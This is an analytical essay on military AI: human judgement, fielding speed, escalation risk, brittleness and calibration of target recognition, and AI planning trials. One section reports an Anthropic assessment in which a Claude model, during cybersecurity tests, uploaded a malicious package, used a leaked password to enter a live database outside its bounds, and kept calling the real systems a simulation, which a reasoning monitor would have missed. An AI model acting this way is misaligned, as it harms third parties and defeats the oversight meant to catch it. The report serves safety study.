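Judgement can also matter more without commanders exercising more of it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". An engineer who sets the score at which a building appears on a target list has made a choice about V and H, perhaps without realising it. The commander did not make that judgement and, if the system is opaque, may never learn of it.

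### Can a language model form a new hypothesis?

Goldfarb and Lindsay do not need to show that machines could never take over judgement. When Georgia Tech publicised their 2022 article, Lindsay left open whether people might one day automate parts of judgement. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) take a firmer view in *AI Command and Staff*, arguing that command requires abductive reasoning and that language models cannot do it.

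The term "abductive" comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) quotes his pattern of reasoning, in which someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, if an enemy division's radios go silent, as one would expect before a move, the division may be about to move. Induction, by contrast, extends a pattern from past cases to the next one. Wilcox and Metcalf use "abductive" for the hardest cases, where the problem has no precedent.

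Some researchers argue that language models learn from existing text and can only extend its patterns, while command decisions have no stable pattern to extend. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. Hunter and Bowen's *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* goes further and argues that more data and computing power cannot fix the problem, because induction is the wrong kind of logic for war. If this is right, commanders will never have to decide whether to follow the brilliant and baffling AI strategist that Hill and Blair imagine.

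The evidence for this is thin, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call theirs "anecdotal and experiential". They rely on Army exercises with GPT-4o in July 2025. In one, the students left Taiwan out of a crisis with China, and the model also failed to raise it. That is a real fault in a planning aid, but it doesn't show that the model can't handle the unprecedented, because countless books and articles about China discuss Taiwan. Freedman's finding also weakens their argument, because if command decisions really had no pattern, a general's experience would be of little use either.

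By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove, which made the claim that AI can only repeat old patterns much harder to defend. Deduction only confirms that a proof works after a person or an AI has thought of it, so replying that mathematics is deduction does not explain how AI systems came up with these proofs.

Language models look weaker in direct tests of abduction, though these tests do not show that they are incapable of it. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. In one set, where the task was to find an explanation that connects two everyday events, the models averaged 84.5% when they chose from a list and 38.2% when they had to write the explanation themselves.

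Another of their tests is close to military intelligence work. The models named the group behind a series of cyber-attacks as evidence arrived over four to six rounds. In 78.5% of 400 runs they gave the same name in every round, although only about a fifth of the final answers were right. Just seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct last one. Most of these models were small or fast, and the researchers had switched off built-in reasoning where they could, so stronger models may do better. Still, the models formed hypotheses easily but had trouble giving them up, which is closer to what Boyd feared in commanders than to what Wilcox and Metcalf say about machines.

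### What mathematics leaves out

Wilcox and Metcalf are more convincing about war than about language models. Mathematical problems are hard, but they are unusually well suited to trial and error. An AI system can try thousands of ideas in private, and a proof checker will reject the bad ones. A commander who wants to know whether a river crossing will work usually gets one attempt, and there may be few similar crossings to learn from.

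Unlike a mathematical proof, a river crossing involves an opponent, who will hide or fake whatever he learns the software looks for. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas objected that its software would have to tell missiles from decoys when nobody could be certain what either would look like before the day of battle, and nobody could test it realistically until then. Modern machine learning is far more capable than the software of the 1980s, but it would still face decoys chosen by the enemy.

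Thin data and deception are problems for human officers too, and a good enough model might one day handle them better than people do. Disputed aims are a different kind of problem. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but a government, its generals and its allies may disagree about what counts as winning and how many deaths it is worth. A model could suggest an answer or predict which one voters would accept, but the government would still have to choose and be accountable for the choice.

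## The case that armed forces are fielding AI faster than they understand it

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes human judgement more valuable. If so, armed forces need time to train the people who will exercise that judgement. Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline* that they are not taking that time, because AI is reaching combat before the necessary training, procedures and tests are in place.

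### From years to months

Sarah Kreps, who teaches government at Cornell University, compares AI with the technologies of the Cold War. Laser-guided bombs were workable during the Vietnam war, and the US Navy made early attempts to manage battles over a computer network, but long trials, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept both in minor roles for years. The delay had disadvantages, but it gave crews and staffs time to learn what the equipment could not do. AI, however, can go from the laboratory to combat in months. India deployed an AI air-defence network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures for using it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly argues that regulation is inadequate because it was designed for weapons that follow fixed rules and do not adapt.

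Kreps describes four routes by which AI reaches the troops.

- Official programmes have senior backing and their own budgets. Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, went from training its algorithms to live use on drone video in under a year.
- Exercises let soldiers try a tool in controlled conditions. At Talisman Sabre in 2025, allied forces used ConductorOS, a program that combines data from many sensors. Such a tool may look readier than it is if nobody in the exercise tries hard enough to jam or deceive it.
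- Units also adopt tools without permission. During exercises in the Pacific, an American soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with a small piloted drone to improve targeting, though no order or training covered the tactic.
- Developers update approved systems in the middle of a war. Ukraine's programmers changed Delta, its battlefield-management system, while units were fighting with it, and new versions arrived in days.

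These examples show that armed forces can field AI quickly, but not that they usually do. Kreps chose fast cases, and the soldier's drone tactic may not have involved AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying software as secure enough for a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months. But slow approval doesn't prevent haste, since a unit that has waited a year for an approved tool has more reason to use an unapproved one.

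### Different thresholds and missing records

Kreps expects the first problems to arise between allies. NATO officials at a naval air station in Sicily have acknowledged that member states use AI systems with different confidence thresholds, the minimum scores at which they act on an output. If software gives an 80% chance that a lorry is a missile launcher, one ally may fire while another sends a second drone to look. Although both have the same data, they waste fuel, duplicate each other's work and may lose the target.

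The different thresholds are real, but the wasted sorties come from a hypothetical exercise that Kreps describes. The problem may also be harder to solve than it sounds, because allies who want a common threshold must first agree on how much civilian harm they would accept to destroy a launcher. They must also check that the scores mean the same thing, since one program's "80%" may be right 80% of the time and another's only 60%.

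Kreps also expects faster fielding to shorten training, so that crews rehearse fewer situations and may misread their equipment when an enemy jams it. Kreps's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, but that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The incident is good evidence that poorly prepared people can make fatal mistakes with working equipment, but it doesn't show that rapid fielding leaves them poorly prepared, because Kreps does not suggest that the navy had rushed Aegis into service.

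Poor records would make such mistakes harder to correct. Opacity already hides how a network reached its answer, and if nobody logs which version of the model was used and what data it was given, a commander cannot find out why a strike went wrong. Unapproved tools are the worst case, because they leave no official record and may leak information. Ukrainian soldiers used the messaging app Telegram to coordinate operations until their government banned it from state-issued devices in September 2024, warning that Russia could use it to track them. Kreps fears that soldiers will use public AI services in the same way, and wants common thresholds and compulsory records.

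### The fear of being slower

Kreps worries mainly about how quickly forces adopt AI, while others worry about how quickly they will fight with it. Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examined how autonomous weapons could affect deterrence by speeding up operations and reducing human control. *Risky Business*, from the nuclear security organisation NTI, reports his warning that a country fighting at machine speed may win a war faster but also lose it faster.

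Fear of a quick defeat could change how governments control their nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that a government that expects to lose a conventional war before it has time to think might plan to launch its nuclear missiles on the first warning of an attack, or give local commanders authority to launch them. The Soviet Union appears to have built a similar system, called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, though sources disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

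*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes the competition for speed as a security dilemma, in which measures that protect one state make others less safe. Suppose two navies are watching each other in a disputed strait, and each needs ten minutes to get permission to fire. One installs software that returns fire within seconds, so the other does too. Neither gains an advantage, and both lose the time in which a lookout might have caught a mistake. If one ship's software then mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, the fleets may exchange several salvos before either admiral hears about the first.

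The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One side automates decisions to act faster | Observed in narrow areas, such as ships' defences against incoming missiles |
| Its rival automates too, for fear of being slower | Officials have voiced the fear, but Scharre names no state that gave up control because of it |
| Fighting outruns the people who could pause it | An analogy with financial markets |
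| A mistake grows into a wider war before anyone stops it | Near misses and simulated crises, but no war |

Financial trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move sharply within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set time when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that no regulator can halt two armies in this way.

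The best-known near miss shows the value of pausing before acting on a machine's warning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but the danger was the same, because a false warning was reported with high confidence and one person had very little time to question it.

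Horowitz also gives reasons why states may not follow this path. Leaders want to control whether a war escalates, and armed forces want weapons that work. Software that spots a missile launch sooner could give a president more time to decide. Horowitz expects the most dangerous automation from states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but he says the evidence to settle the question does not exist yet.

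In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre predicted that it would take decades for war to move faster than humans can think. Such forecasts should be given wide margins of error. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years before machines could do mathematical research, but they were doing it within nine.

### Racing past the tests

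Competition can also speed up fielding, which Scharre treats as a separate danger. A state may skip tests because it fears a rival will field AI first, and the unreliable system it puts into service may then cause an accident. An accident near a rival's forces during a crisis could start a fight that neither side wanted.

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, shows that skipping tests can lead to fatal accidents. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern around the rotors. That pattern later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case does not show that rivalry leads developers to skip tests.

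Even in theory, competition does not always produce a reckless race. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

Scharre's other example, the F-35 fighter, took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight. A service can spend years on contracts and still rush the tests, so the same programme can suffer from both doctrinal lag and premature fielding.

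### Why tactical limits may not hold

Johnson argues that armed forces would do little to contain AI's effects by letting it help with tactical decisions, such as which vehicle to strike, but not strategic ones, such as whether to widen a war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend a division of labour in which machines predict and people judge. Johnson expects automation bias to blur that division, because officers who accept a prediction without checking it are in effect leaving the judgement to the machine. Officers also see only what the software selects for them, and may never learn what it left out. Experiments have found automation bias, but its strength in real headquarters is less certain.

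Johnson next argues that tactical decisions have strategic effects. This is well established and was true long before AI. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a tactical decision, and two governments had to deal with the result. Suppose now that software correctly identifies an enemy radar as part of an air-defence network, and a brigade destroys it. If the radar also warns of nuclear attack, the enemy's leaders may think a nuclear strike is coming. A human analyst could make this mistake too, but AI makes it more likely, mainly by increasing the number of strikes, which leaves less time to consider how the other side might interpret each one.

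Johnson also expects AI to disturb relations between ranks. Junior leaders may alter or ignore their software in ways that conflict with the government's aims. Generals with live data from every unit may be tempted to run small battles from afar, becoming what Johnson calls "tactical generals". Their subordinates would then get less practice at making decisions, and would be least prepared to do so when jamming cut the link to headquarters. Johnson calls this inquiry speculative and offers no case in which AI produced the whole sequence.

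The argument shows that restricting AI to tactical uses gives incomplete protection, but the restriction is still useful. A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions removes the most direct route to disaster, even if a strike on the wrong radar could still lead to one indirectly.

### Tools that nobody trusts

Kane and Chaudhry accept the Pentagon's aim of adopting AI quickly, but argue that its approach is defeating that aim. Under the January 2026 strategy, new models should reach users within 30 days, which leaves little time to find out how they fail. Operators then discover the failures themselves, stop trusting the tools and work around them, so few people in the field use the software the Pentagon has delivered.

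The first step in this argument is well supported. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for all three. The Pentagon also relies heavily on benchmarks that the sellers provide.

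The last step in the argument, that failures lead troops to avoid AI, is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry give no example of troops abandoning an AI tool, and in their main historical case the operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system too much. Those operators ran the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew.

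Horowitz offers a way to reconcile the two. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first. Accidents then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, and only experience brings their trust into line with its performance. In a survey from almost a decade ago, soldiers who called for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. If Horowitz is right, poor testing does harm when operators trust a bad system and again later when they ignore a better one.

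### The cost of waiting

Supporters of fielding AI quickly can reply that caution also leads to deaths. During the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and kept most soldiers on slower muzzle-loaders, although the newer rifles were already mature. Horowitz cites research indicating that this probably hurt the army's performance. Supporters can also argue that existing methods make deadly mistakes, so a new system only has to perform better than those methods.

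That is the right standard, but someone has to measure whether a system meets it. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but this was the latest public figure Kane and Chaudhry could find in August 2026. By then, the software had helped to choose thousands of targets in Iran.

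The longer a bad system would stay in use without a test, the longer a test is worth waiting for. Let *q* be the chance that a new system is better than the old method. Suppose it saves *a* lives per month if it is better and loses *b* lives per month if it is worse. Waiting *t* months for a test loses *q* × *a* × *t* lives on average. Fielding the system untested loses (1 − *q*) × *b* × *d* lives on average, where *d* is the number of months before somebody notices it is worse and withdraws it. If the test is accurate, it saves lives overall when *t* is less than *d* × (1 − *q*) × *b* / (*q* × *a*).

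Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being better, and *a* and *b* are equal. If a bad version would go unnoticed for a year, a test of up to about five months is worthwhile. If crews would notice within a month, the test has to take less than two weeks. Brittleness makes *d* longer by delaying failures, and missing records make it longer by hiding the cause of those failures. For a system whose error could start a nuclear war, *b* is so large that almost any useful test is worth the delay.

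But a five-month test is of little use if the army replaces the model before the test ends. Armed forces that want both speed and safety therefore need more testers and faster tests.

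## How do AI systems perform outside the conditions they were tested in?

Public test results for military AI are scarce, and the best-known ones are several years old. Nearly all of them concern software that recognises objects in images, because engineers can score its labels against the right answers. Most of the evidence on language models comes from civilian tests.

### Image recognition

Maven's score of about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, is an average over many conditions. In bad weather or poor visibility, its score fell below 30%, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited in March 2026. Analysts presumably do worse in those conditions too, but the published figures do not include how much worse, so outsiders cannot compare their performance with Maven's there.

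A change of scenery can reduce a model's performance as much as fog can. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

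A success rate may also leave out false alarms. According to the same review, Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre assessed long after it reached Ukraine. Suppose a staff searches 1,000 square kilometres that contain 200 enemy vehicles, using software that finds 60% of them. At that error rate, the software will flag 120 real vehicles and 10,000 other things, so only about 1% of its alerts will be correct. Staffs can narrow the search with other intelligence or raise the score required for an alert, though the software will then miss more real vehicles. News reports rarely explain whether a figure is the share of targets found, which is 60% in this example, or the share of alerts that are correct, which is about 1%.

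Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson recalls that engineers initially trained the models on pictures of things like wedding cakes, and that the models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. Kane and Chaudhry warn about this kind of rejection, but it was not permanent, because the software improved. When the team ran it on video from a drone strike that a shepherd had nearly walked into, it found the shepherd in less than a second, compared with 40 seconds for the analyst on duty.

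In December 2021, the US Air Force disclosed that an experimental targeting program had performed poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor that viewed the ground at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images of several missiles from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson's estimate that the program was right about 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the test doesn't show which change caused the failure.

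Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes another trial, by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The trial was very small and the detector was an early one, but any human sentry would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box.

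No newer accuracy figures for Maven appear to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image-recognition models, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that they tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The agency has formal evaluation criteria and has accredited two models, according to MeriTalk, so it presumably has accuracy scores. But when its director praised Maven at a conference in May 2025, it was for cutting one unit's targeting work in an exercise from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from public-records requests for years. Maven's accuracy in bad weather may now be 35% or 85%, so the 2024 figures are best treated as a record of past performance.

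### Calibration

Simpson worried less about the Air Force program's low accuracy than about its high confidence. Engineers call a system calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the detections that a calibrated system scores at 90% confidence are correct. In the Air Force test, about one in four were correct.

An uncalibrated score can reverse a decision. Suppose a commander strikes a building only if there is more than an 80% chance that it is a command post and not a home. The software scores 100 buildings at 90% each, so the commander approves all 100 strikes. If the scores are calibrated, 90 strikes hit command posts and 10 hit homes. If the software is as overconfident as the Air Force program was, 25 hit command posts and 75 hit homes.

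Calibration can also hold on average but fail in the conditions where a system is used. Suppose software makes 1,000 detections, all scored at 90% confidence. Of these, 900 come from summer images, and 98% of them are right. The other 100 come from winter images, and 18% of them are right. That makes 882 plus 18, or 900 correct detections, so the software would appear perfectly calibrated in testing. A unit that fought only in winter would find 82% of the detections wrong.

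Engineers can correct the confidence scores after a test, for instance by making the software display "25%" instead of "90%", but the correction works only while conditions resemble those of the test. Officers also have few rules for using the scores. Even Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA who wants the US to adopt image recognition much faster, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that there is limited doctrine on confidence scores and uncertainty.

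Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reported that the leading language models of early 2025 got few of its expert-level questions right and were systematically overconfident. Models have since become far more capable, which improves calibration almost automatically, because a model that always sounds certain is better calibrated if it is usually right. However, this improvement does little to help users identify which answers are wrong.

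### An enemy who adapts

In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, because the enemy still camouflages them. He considers it effective in "massive offensive operations", where targets are in the open. No published trial supports the estimate, though someone who sells semi-autonomous drones has little reason to understate what they can do. Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

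A detector's score can fall even if neither the software nor the enemy's behavior changes, because the vehicles that are easiest to find are destroyed first. Suppose an army has 80 vehicles in the open and 20 under nets, and a detector finds 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. On the first day it finds 72 in the open and 4 under nets, a score of 76%, and artillery destroys them all. That leaves 8 vehicles in the open and 16 under nets. If the detector's success rates for the two groups stay the same, on the second day it will find about 10 of the remaining 24, a score of about 43%.

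A test score measures how a system performed against the enemy as it was when the test images were taken. The score loses its meaning as surviving enemy forces buy more nets, repaint vehicles, build decoys or move into towns. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed collections of images risk "rapid obsolescence". Secrecy makes this worse because classification rules routinely keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining.

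Retraining works when an army puts enough effort into it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in 2022 American officers pressed technology companies to improve Maven's algorithms overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv. The software began to find targets, which the Americans passed on to Ukraine. But a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. A camouflage net is much cheaper than 10,000 labelled images, but every vehicle needs its own net, while one retrained model can serve a whole army. Which side stays ahead probably depends on how fast new images get from the front to the engineers.

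### Best performance and reliability

A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The gap between its best performance, which is what it can do at least once in several attempts, and its reliability, which is what it does every time, grows with the length of a task. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time.

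Mathematicians can tolerate this because they have proof checkers, but an intelligence officer who asks a model to read a hundred photographs has no comparable way to check its answers. Inconsistent answers are also a problem when staffs use language models to draft plans or ask them for advice in a crisis.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both ability and consistency. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged about 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Yet no group of questions was beyond them when they had several tries,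 so they usually had the ability to answer correctly but sometimes failed to use it.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring of 2026, so the test overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. But it also makes the models look more reliable than they would be if someone had hidden the mugs or painted steam on them.

Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern with interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The leading models clicked and dragged accurately, but 57% of their failures came from misreading the picture, most often from misjudging depth. On tasks that let the models see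 the results of their actions as they moved objects, misreading still caused 48 of 63 failures.

This gives commanders less reason to expect a system to detect its own mistake from evidence of the outcome. A model that misreads a photograph of a bridge before a strike may also misread the photograph taken afterwards and wrongly report that the bridge is down.

### When the surroundings turned out to be real

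A system can also recognise unfamiliar conditions and carry on regardless. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the models to attack a fictional target and told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

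In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were a simulation.

Anthropic then tested whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers paused the run and asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. It had received no new evidence, so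 a calibrated estimate should not have changed.

In another experiment, the researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test in roughly 45% of runs, as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when given three steps earlier.

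Anthropic classes this behaviour as misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness, and considers it unlikely in ordinary use. The tests asked for cyberattacks and ran without the usual safeguards. A person whose employer had said "this is a simulation" might also have been slow to doubt it. The incidents are also relevant to brittleness, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within bounds. In the AbductionBench runs, models rarely gave up a wrong first answer as evidence came in, which suggests a similar weakness.

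Armed forces have particular reason to care about AI systems mistaking real situations for simulated ones, since they design exercises to look like war and often run both on the same equipment. A planning assistant that mistakes a real crisis for an exercise could recommend risks that nobody would accept with lives at stake. Reading the assistant's reasoning may not be enough to supervise it. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

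### Where brittleness is shrinking

Brittleness is shrinking fastest in work with text and symbols, especially where someone can check the answers. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made "significant progress" on the exam in six months. Some of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since a new model that fails on different questions from the old ones will look better than it is. But newer models also do better on tasks not chosen this way, such as proving theorems.

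AI models have improved at interpreting images, but unevenly. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about positions in photographs, such as which of several objects is closer. GPT-6 Astra got 94% of these questions right and people got 87%, but the comparison is rough because they answered different subsets. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six leading models solved 11% of tasks that require looking over an image repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96%.

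A model with a higher overall score is not necessarily better at every task either. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a Chinese model, at perceiving colour. A unit that switches to the latest model every few months could therefore end up with one that is better on average but worse at the work the unit needs it for.

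Newer models also behave better in situations like the one that misled Mythos 5. In a simulated copy of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models correctly identified the copy as a simulation in their output before acting.

Nobody has published figures that would show whether military target recognition is getting better in unfamiliar conditions, but there are reasons to expect that it is. Pierson says that large general-purpose models now need fewer hand-labelled images and cope better with new sensors and surroundings, which would reduce the kind of failure that the Air Force saw in 2021. But Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on American drones, although Maven's algorithms could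 sometimes pick out a Chinese destroyer.

The remaining brittleness does the least harm where analysts use the software only to decide where to look. Pierson considers image recognition proven for spotting changes across wide areas and for following ships or vehicles over time. A false alarm in this work takes an analyst a few minutes to check, which is manageable unless there are thousands of them. Targeting often requires more precise identification. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, which takes detailed, recent images of equipment that the enemy is trying to disguise.

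## Does AI improve military planning or only speed it up?

Nobody can tell for certain whether a plan is right before the battle, so trials of planning software tend to measure how long planning takes, which is easy to record. Some also measure validity (whether the plan could work with the forces and weapons available). Hardly any measure whether the staff understand the plan well enough to change it when the enemy does something unexpected. A tool can improve one of these and harm another, though officials often talk about faster planning as if it were better planning.

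### Time

Some of the most detailed figures come from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. These are two-week trials in Las Vegas in which developers build planning tools alongside the crews who might use them. DASH-2, in July 2025, covered one task, choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, developers from six companies and one military team watched crews do the task unaided and then built their tools. At the end, the Air Force compared crews who had the tools with crews who did not.

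In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the best-known result. Crews took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, making it about 400 times faster per option.

A headquarters would save much less time than that, because somebody has to read the options. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, generating and checking ten options takes about three and a half minutes, which is between four and five times faster than the crews. Reported speedups for whole teams are closer to this. In DASH-1, earlier in 2025, AI tools made a staff's decision-making seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates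 with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an air battle manager who said the team could now finish five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier, though a week's practice may account for some of that.

Official figures for DASH-2 vary. Collins reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026) that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16-fold. Ohlund and General Claude were presumably counting different things.

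More options also take longer to read. Two of the companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 20 seconds each, an officer would need 100 minutes to read the options for one problem. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a crew could read only the top few, but then the ranking would largely determine their choice.

The time saved also depends on how much of the job the software speeds up. Officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe an exercise in which software turned a transcript of the staff's discussion into a first draft of an order within 30 minutes. The brigade still needed about 23 hours to complete each of its three orders. If officers would have taken six hours to write such a draft, the software shortened the whole process by about a fifth.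 A program that wrote the draft instantly would save only another half-hour.

The Army's research laboratory hopes its COA-GPT program will cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. That is plausible for generating options, but not for a whole plan that people have to discuss and approve.

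### Validity

General Claude also said that the software's options in DASH-2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. The Air Force said that the software was about as accurate as the crews, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Such faults are easy to fix once somebody notices them. At 70%, though, 90 of the 300 options for a problem would be invalid, and the crew would have to find them.

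In September 2025, DASH-3 set crews from the United States, Canada and Britain a harder task. They had to produce whole courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and other support that an attack would need. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the crews typically took around 19 minutes, and that only 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

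This is good evidence that AI can produce better plans as well as faster ones, at least on short tactical problems with the data supplied, but it is weaker evidence about staffs in general. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the Air Force had deliberately stressed the crews and given them problems outside their usual work. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The test was fair in one respect, because wartime headquarters also contain tired junior staff with too much to read, but it does not show how experienced planners would do on familiar problems.

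The best tool also relied on its developers, who had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. A unit in combat would need people and time for this preparation, which the figure of under a minute does not include.

The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. If seven tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, luck alone would raise the top tool's score to about 91% on average. The Air Force did not report how many plans it scored, how the other tools did or how well the best crew performed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that even useful plans needed more work.

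DASH-3 also did little to test for the mistake with the infrared weapon. The simulation could not fully model weather, so people announced its effects themselves, such as the closure of an airfield. A tool that ignored cloud cover could therefore have scored well.

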